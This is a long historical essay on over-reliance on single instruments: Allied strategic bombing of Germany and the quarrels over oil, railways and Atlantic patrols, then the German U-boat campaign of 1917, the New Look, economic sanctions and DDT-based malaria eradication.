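Oil plants were too large and complicated for the Germans to break up and move easily. Bombers first attacked Leuna, the largest synthetic plant, on 12 May 1944, and several thousand workers had part of it running again in about ten days. The bombers returned on 28 May, and the cycle of bombing and repair continued through twenty-two attacks. Leuna averaged 9 percent of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. The same plants made nitrogen for explosives, so the attacks also left the Germans packing shells partly with rock salt.

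Railways and canals carried the coal on which everything else ran. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called the attack on them the decisive blow to the German economy. (Allied commanders had quarrelled bitterly in 1944 over whether to bomb railways or oil.)

Attacks on cities did much less to production and had no substantial effect on it until the autumn of 1944, partly because most factories stood on the edges of towns. The attacks also provided a rough test of Cherwell's forecast. Allied aircraft dropped more than 630,000 tons of bombs on Germany in 1943 and the second half of 1944 alone, three times what he had thought necessary, although they aimed many of those bombs at other targets. By the end of the war about 7.5 million Germans had lost their homes, roughly a third of the number he had forecast.

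The evidence on morale does not fully support either side. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws on interviews with 3,711 civilians in thirty-four towns, some unbombed and others hit with tens of thousands of tons of bombs. Bombing made people frightened, apathetic and ready to give up, rather than stiffening their resistance as Churchill thought the German raids had done in Britain. Morale was much lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, but it was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in the lightly bombed ones.

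People still went to work. They were used to obeying orders, and the Gestapo arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence in 1944. The interviews took place in June and July 1945, when Germans had good reason to tell Americans that they had lost faith in Hitler long ago, so the answers might exaggerate how far morale fell. But this makes the central finding harder to dismiss, because people who said they had despaired had still done their jobs. Cherwell had assumed that breaking German morale would end the war, and he had not considered that a police state could keep demoralised people working.

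### When was "not yet" a fair answer?

After each disappointment, believers in bombing tended to pick a new target, ask for more bombers, or say that nobody had properly tested the theory. These responses were sometimes sensible.

A new target makes sense when planners know why the old one failed. Oil was a better choice than ball bearings because the Germans could not disperse the plants or live for long on their stocks. But planners can always find another target in an economy. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that destroying Germany's electric generating stations, which the Allies had never seriously attacked, would have had serious effects. That may be right, but people had said much the same about ball bearings. If planners blame each failure only on the last target, they never test the theory behind their choice of targets.

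More bombers can help when damage must be done faster than it can be repaired. Raids on the Ruhr in 1943 cut its steel output by about 10 percent, and far heavier ones in the second half of 1944 cut it by 80 percent, so a request for a larger force after the first campaign would have been reasonable. The Air Staff's request of 1941 is harder to defend because, under its method, any fall in accuracy became a reason to ask for more aircraft. The Air Staff's claim that 4,000 bombers would win in six months was specific enough to test, but it survived untested because Britain could not supply that many bombers while also fighting at sea and in the Middle East.

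The argument that the theory had not been properly tried was strongest after Schweinfurt. Critics could see that escorts and repeated attacks were missing, and when the Americans supplied both, the campaign against oil worked. The argument was much weaker for morale. In 1947, after the Allies had dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, the Survey's morale division still suggested that, with better research and propaganda to guide the bombing, its effect on morale might have been "perhaps even crucial". The division did not say what result would have persuaded it that breaking morale was the wrong aim.

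### Important or sufficient?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe". It judged that Germany's economic collapse would have forced the army to stop fighting within a few months, even without an invasion of Germany itself. Webster and Frankland, who are severe about Bomber Command's early years, also thought that the British and American bombers together were ultimately decisive.

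Bombing also had effects that a count of wrecked factories leaves out. Singleton had pointed out in 1942 that bombing would keep German fighters, guns and searchlights at home, away from the front. By 1944 as many as 350,000 people were repairing oil plants or building new ones underground. In the Ruhr in 1943, air raid alerts reduced steel output more than the bombs did, because people stopped work whether or not the bombers hit anything.

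This is a strong case that bombing was important. Whether it was sufficient is a separate question, and the word "decisive" tends to blur the two. The Survey's verdict covers air power in all its uses, including patrols against submarines and support for armies, and it describes a plan in which invasion was to settle the war. (Even the verdict was open to argument. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett drew heavily on the Survey and believed that it would take thousands of atomic bombs to produce decisive results against the Soviet Union. Torrey, who had worked on part of the Survey, thought that it pointed to quite different conclusions.)

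The bombers' best results also depended on ground armies. Germany lost its Romanian oil for good when the Soviet army occupied Romania in August 1944. Germany's monthly steel output fell by about 1.6 million tons between July and December of that year, and nearly a third of the loss came from territory that Allied armies had taken. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no petrol, largely because of the bombing, and Soviet troops overran them.

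## How did belief in bombing obstruct joint planning?

Bombers needed help from armies and navies, which also wanted help from them. In 1942 British admirals asked for long-range aircraft to protect convoys. In early 1944 the planners of the Normandy landings asked for raids on French railways, and later that year the head of the RAF told his own bomber force to concentrate on oil. Bomber Command's leaders resisted all three because they thought the bombing they were already doing would win the war.

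### Forty aircraft for the Atlantic

German submarines, or U-boats, surfaced to hunt convoys because underwater they ran on electric motors and were too slow to keep up. An aircraft could therefore protect a convoy just by forcing the U-boats to dive. In 1942 land-based aircraft covered both ends of the route between North America and Britain but could not reach the middle. The Germans gathered their U-boats in this "air gap", about 300 miles across and 600 miles from north to south.

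The B-24 Liberator, an American four-engined bomber, could reach the gap if mechanics removed some of its guns and added fuel tanks. Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that worked over the sea, had one squadron of these very-long-range Liberators, with ten aircraft at most.

Goette (2005), in *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"*, traces the navy's requests for more aircraft. In February 1942 it asked for nine squadrons of heavy American bombers, and the Air Staff refused. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, said that sending Liberators to search an ocean for "fleeting" targets would waste them when German morale was low. In April a Cabinet committee gave Coastal Command eight of the next twenty-two Liberators. In May the navy's minister asked Churchill for the loan of two squadrons. Churchill passed the request to Harris, by then the head of Bomber Command,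 who replied that he needed the aircraft, and Churchill turned the navy down. In June Cherwell suggested that Coastal Command should fly its existing aircraft more often, and Portal agreed.

In August, Harris wrote that hunting submarines at sea was like looking for needles in a haystack, whereas his bombers attacked the source of German naval power. This would have been a good argument if the bombers had been doing serious damage to German industry, but British investigators estimated after the war that bombing had reduced German war production in 1942 by 0.5 percent.

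On 24 October Churchill still wanted bombing to have "the first place in our air effort". He then learned that U-boats had sunk ninety-four ships that month. In early November he convened a committee that could give binding orders to any ministry or headquarters. At its first meeting the head of Coastal Command, Sir Philip Joubert, said he could close the gap with forty very-long-range Liberators. Two weeks later the committee put the defence of shipping above bombing and ordered the conversion of thirty-three Liberators that Coastal Command already had.

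The work went slowly. By early February 1943 only two of the thirty-three were flying. The Allies lost ninety-seven ships in the first twenty days of March, and at the end of that month Coastal Command had twenty very-long-range aircraft fit for operations. By mid-May forty-one of these Liberators were operating over the Atlantic, almost exactly the number Joubert had asked for. Small aircraft carriers, extra warships and decoded German signals helped too. The Allies destroyed forty-one U-boats in the May battles, and the Germans withdrew the rest from the mid-Atlantic.

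Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the British navy's war, thought Britain had come very close to losing the Atlantic that spring. He wrote that if it had lost, the main cause would have been the lack of two more squadrons.

### What one Liberator was worth

Using an aircraft for one job means giving up what it could have achieved in the best alternative. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, describes how the physicist Blackett, then working for the navy, calculated in February 1943 what one Liberator could achieve over the Atlantic. In Blackett's records, convoys lost 75 ships over 43 days without air cover and 24 ships over 38 days with it. Aircraft made 147 flights to provide that cover.

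75 ÷ 43 = 1.74 ships lost per day without cover

24 ÷ 38 = 0.63 ships lost per day with cover

1.74 − 0.63 = 1.11 ships saved per day

147 ÷ 38 = 3.87 flights per day

3.87 ÷ 1.11 = 3.5 flights to save one ship

A Liberator lasted about 45 flights over the Atlantic, so it would save about thirteen ships. It would also sink about one U-boat, because the 147 flights had led to 43 attacks and roughly 8 percent of attacks succeeded:

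45 × (43 ÷ 147) × 0.08 = 1.05.

Blackett reckoned that sinking a U-boat saved three more ships, which brought the total to sixteen.

The alternative was to send the aircraft to Germany. Cherwell estimated that an average bomber sent there would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime, at best half of them on a town. Blackett's paper did not compare the two uses, but MacKay does, and concludes that a Liberator clearly did more good over the Atlantic. Diverting forty aircraft would also have made little difference to the bombing campaign, since Cherwell was counting on 10,000 new bombers by the middle of 1943.

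The calculation may overstate the aircraft's effect, because days with and without air cover may have differed in other ways, such as how many U-boats were nearby. Halving the estimate would still mean that one Liberator saved six or seven ships. The figure also applied only while the gap in air cover was open, because another Liberator would have added much less once every convoy had cover.

Harris replied that there were so many U-boats that the benefit seemed to him "so small as to be negligible". MacKay points out that Harris gave no grounds for this. Portal, however, found Blackett's work persuasive. In March 1943 he decided to convert all ninety Liberators due to reach the RAF, so at least one senior believer in bombing changed his mind when he saw good figures.

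### Was bombing to blame for the delay?

Benbow (2014), in *The Admiralty, the Air Ministry and the Battle of the Atlantic, 1940-43*, blames the RAF's leaders, who he thinks were obsessed with winning the war by bombing. He notes that the navy was asking for about as many aircraft as Bomber Command lost on one fairly bad night. The RAF would have kept these aircraft, since Coastal Command belonged to it.

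Christopher Bell disagrees, and puts the British delay down mainly to muddle and poor communication between the navy, the Air Ministry and Coastal Command. In *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay* (2024), he writes that most of the Liberators that eventually closed the gap were already with Coastal Command in the second half of 1942, hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, off western France. *Did Churchill Prolong the Battle of the Atlantic?* (Bell, 2016) explains that the Air Ministry had judged Liberators unsuitable for night raids on Germany because their exhaust flames made them easy targets. Churchill backed the plan to convert them as soon as he heard it. Bell adds that the United States also had Liberators and small carriers that it could have sent.

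Goette's evidence supports part of this. Coastal Command received thirty-two Liberators between July and September 1942 and could have given them the range to reach the gap, but sent them to the Bay of Biscay instead. Joubert had written that attacking submarines was much more valuable than the "passive defence" of escorting convoys. Coastal Command therefore shared the bomber men's preference for attack over defence.

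Bell is right that nobody had to take those Liberators away from Bomber Command. Belief in bombing still explains why Coastal Command was short of aircraft in general, which Bell accepts, and with more aircraft it would have had less need to choose between the bay and the gap. He also argues, correctly, that any aircraft the navy got earlier in 1942 would have needed long modifications before they could reach the gap. That makes the refusal in May look worse, because the mechanics could have started work on them six months sooner.

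### Railways or oil before Normandy

In December 1943 Harris told the Air Ministry that his Lancaster bombers could bring Germany to the point of surrender by 1 April 1944. If he was right, the Allies hardly needed the landing in France they were planning for that spring.

General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, had to stop the Germans from bringing up reinforcements faster than his own troops could land. His deputy, Sir Arthur Tedder, was an airman, but he saw air power as one of several tools that worked together, as the RAF officer Peter Gray notes in a review of Biddle's history. Tedder and Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the bombing of railways in Italy, proposed attacking railway yards and repair shops in France and Belgium in the months before the landings. Trains that broke down would go unrepaired, and German divisions would have to travel slowly by road.

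Harris argued in January that this would misuse his force. His crews had trained to bomb cities at night and could not reliably hit anything as small as a railway yard, and German industry would recover while they tried. He said they could best help the army by continuing to bomb Germany.

General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, also opposed the railway plan. In March he proposed a more specific alternative, attacking the plants and refineries that made Germany's oil. An intelligence paper from Eisenhower's own headquarters, SHAEF's *Axis oil position* (1944), supported the idea. It calculated that removing two thirds of German oil output could bring about the collapse of German resistance.

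Harris's objection was easy to test, and Portal had him test it. On the night of 6 March, Harris's bombers attacked the railway yards at Trappes, near Paris, and put them out of use for weeks. Most of the trial raids that followed went much better than he had predicted. New methods of marking targets, which Bomber Command had developed largely for raids on cities, also worked on railway yards. *A Practical Prophet?*, Kudrycz's sympathetic study of Harris, says that nobody was more surprised than Harris by how well his force supported the landings.

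Portal, Eisenhower, Tedder, Spaatz and Harris met on 25 March to choose between Spaatz's plan to bomb oil targets and a plan to bomb the railways. Eisenhower chose the railways, mainly because time was short. The landings were little more than two months away, and Germany had stocks of oil, so Spaatz's plan would take months to affect the fighting. Nobody could promise that bombing the railways would stop German traffic, but Eisenhower thought that even a modest reduction would help his troops in the first weeks ashore.

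Eisenhower also wanted the authority to carry out the choice. The historian Richard Davis writes that a single Anglo-American command for the bombing of Germany "proved elusive", so he had to rely on two bomber forces that did not answer to him. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that he would ask to be relieved if the matter was not settled. In mid-April the British and American chiefs gave him direction of both forces.

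The remaining worry was French civilian casualties. Early British forecasts ranged from 80,000 to 160,000 dead and injured, and Churchill wanted to keep deaths below 10,000. Counts of those killed before the landings vary with the raids they include, but most fall between about 10,000 and 16,000. This terrible toll probably exceeded Churchill's limit, but it was well below the number feared by the forecasters, who had assumed much less accurate bombing.

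Spaatz still wanted to bomb oil targets. In May Eisenhower let him use some days of clear weather to attack oil plants in Germany, and German production of aviation fuel soon collapsed. On 10 June, four days after the landings, Spaatz's headquarters had a new plan that put oil first, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history. Eisenhower was sympathetic to the plan.

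Oil turned out to be one of the best targets of the war, and the joint plan had put it second. Enforcing that plan without exceptions would have prevented the early oil raids. Eisenhower may still have been right in March, because he needed results in June and the worst of the fuel shortage came in the autumn. But Spaatz's plan shows that a service arguing for its own idea against a joint plan may know something the joint planners have undervalued. Spaatz could also say which plants he wanted to hit and how their loss would weaken the German forces, while Harris was much vaguer about how bombing cities would weaken them.

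### Portal against Harris on oil

Eisenhower gave up direct control of the heavy bombers in September 1944, and new orders made oil the first target. By then Bomber Command could often hit such targets at night. But Harris wanted to finish destroying Germany's industrial cities. He worried that supporting the invasion had given Germans at home six months or more to recover. He called targets like oil and ball bearings "panaceas", or supposed cure-alls.

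Kudrycz thinks his position made more sense than critics allow. Experts had repeatedly changed their minds about which industry was vital, and the Americans had suffered badly at Schweinfurt attacking one of their choices. Many of the targets were hard to find. In January 1941 the heads of the three British services had made oil the main bombing target, but the bombers of that time could not hit the plants well enough to matter.

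Harris also said that he was following his orders. The Allies' main bombing directives of 1943 were vague enough to support attacks on cities as well as on particular industries, partly because of Harris himself. While officers were drafting the second directive, he asked for a direct reference to undermining German morale, and they added it.

In a letter to Portal on 12 December 1944, Harris gave his research section's estimate that the Allies would need 56,000 flights and 226,000 tons of bombs to knock out all the enemy's oil plants in the west and keep them out of action. He added that his section's estimates had proved reliable in the past, unlike Zuckerman's. In 1942 Cherwell had been willing to send 400,000 tons of bombs to Germany so that half of it would fall on the towns. Even on Harris's figures, shutting down the western oil plants would have taken little more than half that tonnage.

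Others in the RAF were getting impatient. In a minute of 21 December, S. O. Bufton, who directed bomber operations on the Air Staff, complained of an "apparent loss of interest in the attack of oil" and warned that the German air force was reviving. The next day, Portal replied to Harris that he was disappointed Harris could not put his heart into attacking oil. He argued that the raids had already produced results and that Harris should welcome a chance to enlarge the RAF's part in the war.

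Harris did attack oil targets despite his doubts. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that Bomber Command struck oil producers in western Germany even at the height of the Battle of the Bulge, the German counter-offensive that December. But a commander weighs weather forecasts and routes when he chooses each night's target, and his superiors can't easily tell a sound reason for bombing a city from an excuse. In January Harris told Portal that he had no faith in the oil policy and offered to resign. Portal kept him and said that only the end of the war would show who was right.

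According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, air commanders in January 1945 did not realise how much their recent attacks had achieved. Even so, Harris was inconsistent. He demanded that supporters of bombing oil targets show how much effort their plan would take and whether it would work, yet he still wanted to return to bombing cities after his own forecast that bombing would force a surrender by April 1944 had failed.

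### How the bomber men resisted joint tasks

Calling a task a "diversion" made it easier to refuse, because an officer who asks for a diversion has to justify taking aircraft from the main effort, which keeps them by default. The paper of January 1941, signed by Pound, Dill and Portal (1941) for the navy, army and air force, listed raids on invasion ports and enemy warships as the only "diversions" permitted from bombing oil and morale. Benbow found airmen describing other uses of bombers as "plunder" and even "robbery". What counted as a diversion depended on what the speaker considered the main effort. Oil was the main effort in 1941, but by late 1944 Harris saw it as a distraction from bombing cities. In Portal's minute of 26 January 1945, oil was again the priority, and he saw no case for diverting the bombers on a large scale to the land battle in the west.

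The bomber commanders also got to judge their own usefulness. Churchill was sensible to ask Harris how losing two squadrons would affect Bomber Command, because Harris knew best. But the decision also depended on how much those squadrons would help convoys, which Harris could not say. He measured his success by damage to German cities, and by that measure an aircraft over the Atlantic achieved nothing. Blackett's calculation was useful because it put a figure on the benefit to convoys.

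Airmen also resisted because a separate air force seemed to need its own way of winning. According to Peter Gray's review, when Trenchard returned to lead the RAF after the First World War, too many men had died and the new service's survival was too uncertain for him to take back what he had said about bombing. Worry about the independence of air forces lasted long after 1945. In his foreword to Colin Gray's *Airpower for Strategic Effect* (2012), Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, writes that when aircraft mainly supported ground troops in the wars of the 2000s, people began asking why the United States needed an independent air force.

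Colin Gray argues that enthusiasts undersold air power by promising too much. The events of 1943 and 1944 support his argument. Aircraft helped to save the Atlantic convoys and hindered the German defence of Normandy. Harris had tried to keep his bombers out of both tasks.

This would have mattered less if someone above the services had chosen firmly between them. Benbow lists the labels that Churchill's government gave to various air and naval programmes, including "highest priority", "absolute priority", "extreme priority" and "supreme priority". With so many programmes at the top, nobody could use the labels to decide which should get the next Liberator. The committee of November 1942 could make that kind of decision, and so could Eisenhower once he had direction of the bombers. He could also change his mind, and on 8 January 1945, during the Battle of the Bulge, he agreed to release the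 heavy bombers from the land campaign to attack the oil plants again.

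## Have other instruments been trusted in the same way?

A German admiral promised to break Britain in five months with submarines, nearly twenty-five years before Portal told Churchill that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six. American defence planners, diplomats and public health officials have also expected a great deal from a single instrument. Most had numbers to support their promises, and some still have good defenders.

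### The submarine campaign of 1917

By late 1916 a British naval blockade was causing hunger in Germany. German submarines were already sinking merchant ships, but the government limited their attacks, partly to avoid war with the United States. In an unrestricted campaign, they would sink any ship bound for Britain, including neutral ones, without warning.

In a letter of 22 December, Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German naval staff, told Paul von Hindenburg, chief of the army's general staff, that an unrestricted submarine campaign would force England to sue for peace within five months. He wrote that it had to start by 1 February to bring peace before the summer harvest, and he called it the only means of winning the war.

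Holtzendorff had spent sixteen months on the case. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, describes the experts he gathered, among them a banker, two grain merchants and a professor of economics. They collected figures from British newspapers, grain trade journals and Lloyd's Register of shipping. Britain had about 20 million tons of merchant ships, but its armed forces and allies were using much of that. Port records suggested that only about 10.75 million tons were supplying the country, of which some 3 million were neutral. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear would keep two fifths of the neutral ships away. The sum for five months went roughly like this:

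5 × 600,000 = 3,000,000 tons sunk

0.4 × 3,000,000 = 1,200,000 tons frightened away

4,200,000 ÷ 10,750,000 = 39 percent of the shipping that supplied Britain.

Holtzendorff used the same method to estimate that the existing limited campaign would deprive Britain of only about 18 percent of its shipping, a loss he thought it could bear. His calculation left out ships that Britain might build, seize or move from other work.

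The poor harvest of 1916 made the timing attractive, because Holtzendorff expected North America to have almost no wheat to spare from February. Britain would have to fetch its grain from Argentina, India and Australia, and the longer voyages would occupy another 720,000 tons of shipping. His experts estimated that Britain had enough wheat for about twelve and a half weeks. They also concluded that a shortage of pit props would stop coal production, because British mines held up their tunnels with Scandinavian timber.

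The prediction that shortages would lead Britain to surrender depended on opinions about the British. Holtzendorff wrote that their government lacked the authority to ration food and that the people lacked the discipline to put up with rationing. He also called panic "an absolutely essential prerequisite of success", so by his own account sinking ships alone would not be enough. He accepted that the campaign would probably bring in the United States, but thought the Americans could not find enough ships to send many troops in time. He dismissed convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships, because he thought they would be slow, clog the ports and give submarines an easy target.

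Some German leaders objected, including the minister Karl Helfferich, who attacked the navy's statistics three times in the second half of 1916. But Herwig observes that even the bitterest opponents argued on the navy's terms, about tonnage and grain, much as Tizard later argued with Cherwell about tons of bombs. On 9 January 1917 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, supported what he called Germany's "last card".

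The submarines then sank almost exactly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had forecast. He had predicted 600,000 tons a month for four months and 500,000 a month after that. They sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two. The six-month total was about 3.5 million tons, against a forecast of 3.4 million. In April Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told an American admiral that he could see no solution at all. But Britain had not asked for peace by 1 August.

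The main reason seems to be that total tonnage was the wrong thing to count. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, and the government put grain ahead of other cargoes. It also delayed house building and sent the timber to the mines. Bakers mixed other flours into the bread, which saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat flour in 1917 and 1918, slightly more than the entire supply the German experts thought the country had. British farmers had grown little wheat before the war, only 43 acres for every thousand people against 308 in Germany, so they had plenty of grassland left to plough. They ploughed about a million acres of it in 1917 and about as much in 1918. Some of this came too late to matter by August, but it meant that Germany could not expect to win just by continuing for longer.

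Herwig reports that working-class families ate as much bread, flour and milk in 1917 and 1918 as before the war. Adjustments at home eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, more than the 4.2 million Holtzendorff had hoped to remove. Holtzendorff's experts had called a modern economy "a masterpiece of precision machinery" that would keep breaking down once disrupted. Herwig prefers the historian Avner Offer's description, "a self-repairing mechanism". The American lecturers who taught the industrial web theory in the 1930s made the same mistake as the Germans, even though they had the experience of 1917 to draw on.

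Britain adopted convoys on a large scale in the summer of 1917, and they worked much better than Holtzendorff expected. Of about 95,000 ships that sailed across the Atlantic in convoys, 393 were lost, or one in 240.

The United States declared war on 6 April. Holtzendorff was right that its army would arrive slowly, and only 225,000 American soldiers had landed in France by the end of the year. By the summer of 1918, however, half a million were at the front and 10,000 more were arriving every day. Nearly half of the men the American navy escorted to France crossed in eighteen large German ships that had been sheltering in American ports. Holtzendorff had arranged for sabotage to keep most such ships out of use for the first few months. The Russian Empire collapsed within two months of the campaign's start, so Germany gained a powerful new enemy just as an old one was failing.

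Holtzendorff had promised peace by August 1917, and his argument for risking war with America depended on that date. His defenders can quote Lloyd George, the British prime minister, who wrote after the war that the submarines had very nearly destroyed Britain's sea power, and Churchill, who thought the Allies had been in danger of collapse. Both were right to be frightened at the April rate of loss, but the collapse Churchill feared would have come in 1918, after Holtzendorff's deadline.

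Another defence is that Germany had too few submarines. It began the campaign with 111, and Herwig estimates that about 32 were on patrol at any one time. A naval study in 1914 had called for at least 222. Between September 1915 and May 1916, while politicians and newspapers argued about whether the submarine could win the war, the navy ordered none. More submarines might well have won the war, but the forecast was still wrong, because the existing fleet sank the tonnage that Holtzendorff had said would be enough.

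The best defence of Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare is that the country was desperate. The German health office later blamed the blockade for 730,000 deaths, and Holtzendorff expected a long war to end in exhaustion and defeat. Hindenburg said on the eve of the decision that the situation could not get any worse, but it could, because the limited campaign was already sinking about 400,000 tons a month and the United States was still neutral. Germany gave up that neutrality for about 200,000 extra tons a month and a guess about British morale.

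### Nuclear retaliation under Eisenhower

With the New Look, the Eisenhower administration made a more modest promise, that the threat of nuclear bombing would prevent a major war at a price the United States could afford for decades. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the country would depend mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, by means and at places of its own choosing.

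Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to save money. He had taken office during the Korean War, which was expensive and fought largely by infantry. He expected a long contest with the Soviet Union and feared that military spending on the Korean scale would eventually damage the American economy. Nuclear weapons offered far more destructive power per dollar than an army large enough to match the Soviet and Chinese armies. The American army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960, while the air force received the largest share of the defence budget.

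General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959 and the author of *The Uncertain Trumpet*, was among the critics who thought the policy useless in small wars. He was hardly neutral, since the army had lost more than any other service from the New Look, but his point was a good one. The threat to bomb Moscow did little to help the French at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communist forces besieged their garrison a few months after Dulles's speech. American officials discussed air strikes but decided against them, and the garrison surrendered in May 1954.

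John F. Kennedy took up Taylor's alternative, flexible response, when he became president in 1961. It required larger conventional forces so that the United States could answer a limited attack in a limited way.

Defenders of the New Look have a stronger case than Holtzendorff's. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe or the United States, and Americans fought no war on the scale of Korea between the 1953 armistice and the end of Eisenhower's presidency. Eisenhower also relied on alliances and covert operations, so the policy depended less on a single instrument than Dulles's speech suggests. A defender might add that the larger army of the 1960s went to Vietnam, and that a president who cannot easily fight a limited war is less likely to start one.

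The Soviet leaders may never have meant to attack, in which case a smaller, cheaper force would have worked as well. But a planner has to guard against some dangers without knowing how likely they are, and Eisenhower chose to guard against the worst one.

### Economic sanctions

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson told American audiences that a boycotted nation would soon surrender and nobody would need to use force. Governments still impose sanctions, which restrict a country's trade or finance to change its behaviour, partly in that hope. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a commentary from an American research institute, describes growing confidence in Washington after the sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme under President Obama. It calls sanctions the primary instrument of the first Trump administration.

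The evidence here is a count of past cases. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and judged that they had worked in 40, a little over a third. Academics had generally been sceptical, and this was high enough to change many minds. Then in 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape went through the 40 successes again and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of the 115. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports how he classified most of the others:

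| Pape's view of the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect force settled the matter | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| A trade dispute, outside his definition of sanctions | 6 |
| Rejected on other grounds (the remainder) | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

The disagreements over the eight failures are about what happened, and historians could in principle settle them. Whether the six trade disputes count depends on how one defines sanctions. Pape was interested in sanctions with political aims, such as making a government withdraw its troops, and we can learn little about those from a quarrel over tariffs.

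The eighteen cases involving force make up more than half of the disagreement, and they are disputed because Hufbauer's team and Pape asked different questions. Hufbauer's team scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. A case could therefore pass with two threes, meaning that the country got part of what it wanted and sanctions were one of several causes. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve major political goals without force, so he counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands and nothing else explained the concession better.

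If one country blockades another's trade and then invades, Hufbauer's team may give the sanctions some credit while Pape credits the army, and both can be right. Adding the eighteen cases back to Pape's five would give 23 successes in 115, or 20 percent, but even that would not show that sanctions had worked alone. The dispute resembles the one over whether bombing in 1945 was sufficient or only important.

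Elliott defended the original count, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of the study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), extended the analysis to 174 cases. More cases make the percentages steadier but don't determine what should count as a success. CNAS says about 40 percent of conventional sanctions produce "some meaningful behavioral change", which is a looser standard than Pape's.

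Hufbauer has never claimed that sanctions usually succeed. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, whose title called them "No All-Purpose Cure", he wrote that success, like beauty, "is in the eye of the beholder". Defenders of sanctions also value them as a step between friendly relations and open war. This is a reasonable argument, because a government may sensibly try something that works one time in three if the next step is an invasion, provided it counts the harm to ordinary people in the target country. It should also decide beforehand what to do if sanctions fail, which is the likelier result even by the most favourable of these counts. A government that expects sanctions alone to settle a dispute is expecting more than their advocates have found.

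### DDT and malaria

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. The programme relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses to kill mosquitoes that rested there. Earlier sprays had to be reapplied every week, but DDT lasted six months or a year, so it was practical even in remote villages.

The UN Economic and Social Council's *862nd Meeting* (1955) records how an official of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, described the promise of spraying. Teams would spray every house for about four years, and specialists would keep watch for another four. After that, ordinary health services could deal with any cases arriving from abroad. The annual cost would rise from $14 million to $65 million, but governments could eventually stop spraying.

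This confidence had some good science behind it. A malaria parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for a number of days before the insect can infect anybody, and most of the benefit of spraying comes from killing mosquitoes during that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parasite needs ten days and that 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day. The share that live long enough to become dangerous is

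0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 percent, the share becomes

0.7¹⁰ = 0.03.

Draining marshes to halve the number of mosquitoes that hatch would only halve the number of dangerous ones, whereas spraying in this example removes more than nine tenths of them. The campaign took this argument from the epidemiologist George Macdonald's mathematical model. Once each case of malaria leads on average to less than one new case, the disease dies out. Early campaigns, including one in Greece, had also shown that malaria did not necessarily return when spraying stopped.

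The mathematics showed that spraying was powerful where mosquitoes rested indoors and DDT still killed them, but it did not justify dropping everything else, as the programme largely did. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the programme stopped draining breeding sites and protecting people against bites. At first its planners thought even malaria drugs were unnecessary. International money went only to countries that adopted the standard plan. The organisers assumed they already knew enough to do without more research, and they replaced many experienced malaria specialists with newly trained staff who were less likely to adapt the plan to local conditions. *Epidemiologic Examination of the Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (Scholtens, Kaiser and Langmuir, 1972) summarises the change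 as one from multiple means of control to "the single method of indoor insecticide spraying".

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, looked like the best proof that spraying worked. The island had 91,990 recorded cases of malaria in 1953, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*. In 1963 it had 17, 11 of them caught abroad. That April, the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and spraying resumed where they did, but cases kept rising. In 1969 there were 537,700, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*.

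In Sri Lanka, malaria surveillance failed before DDT resistance was discovered. According to Nájera and colleagues, the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration after 1963, and it made no use of thirty years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to strike. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) dates the first discovery of DDT resistance on the island to 1969, when the epidemic was already enormous. Mosquitoes that survive an insecticide pass on their resistance to their offspring, and some resistance may have gone unnoticed before then. It did hamper later control, and the country switched to another insecticide in 1977.

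*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) lists 75 resurgences in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s. Earlier writers had blamed weakened control programmes, at least in part, for 68 of them (91 percent), and resistance to insecticides or drugs for only 24 (32 percent). Most of these explanations were asserted without much analysis, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In India, one of the better documented cases, malaria had fallen to about 100,000 cases in 1965. An American commitment to supply DDT then ended, India could not replace all of the DDT, and by 1976 there were 6 million cases.

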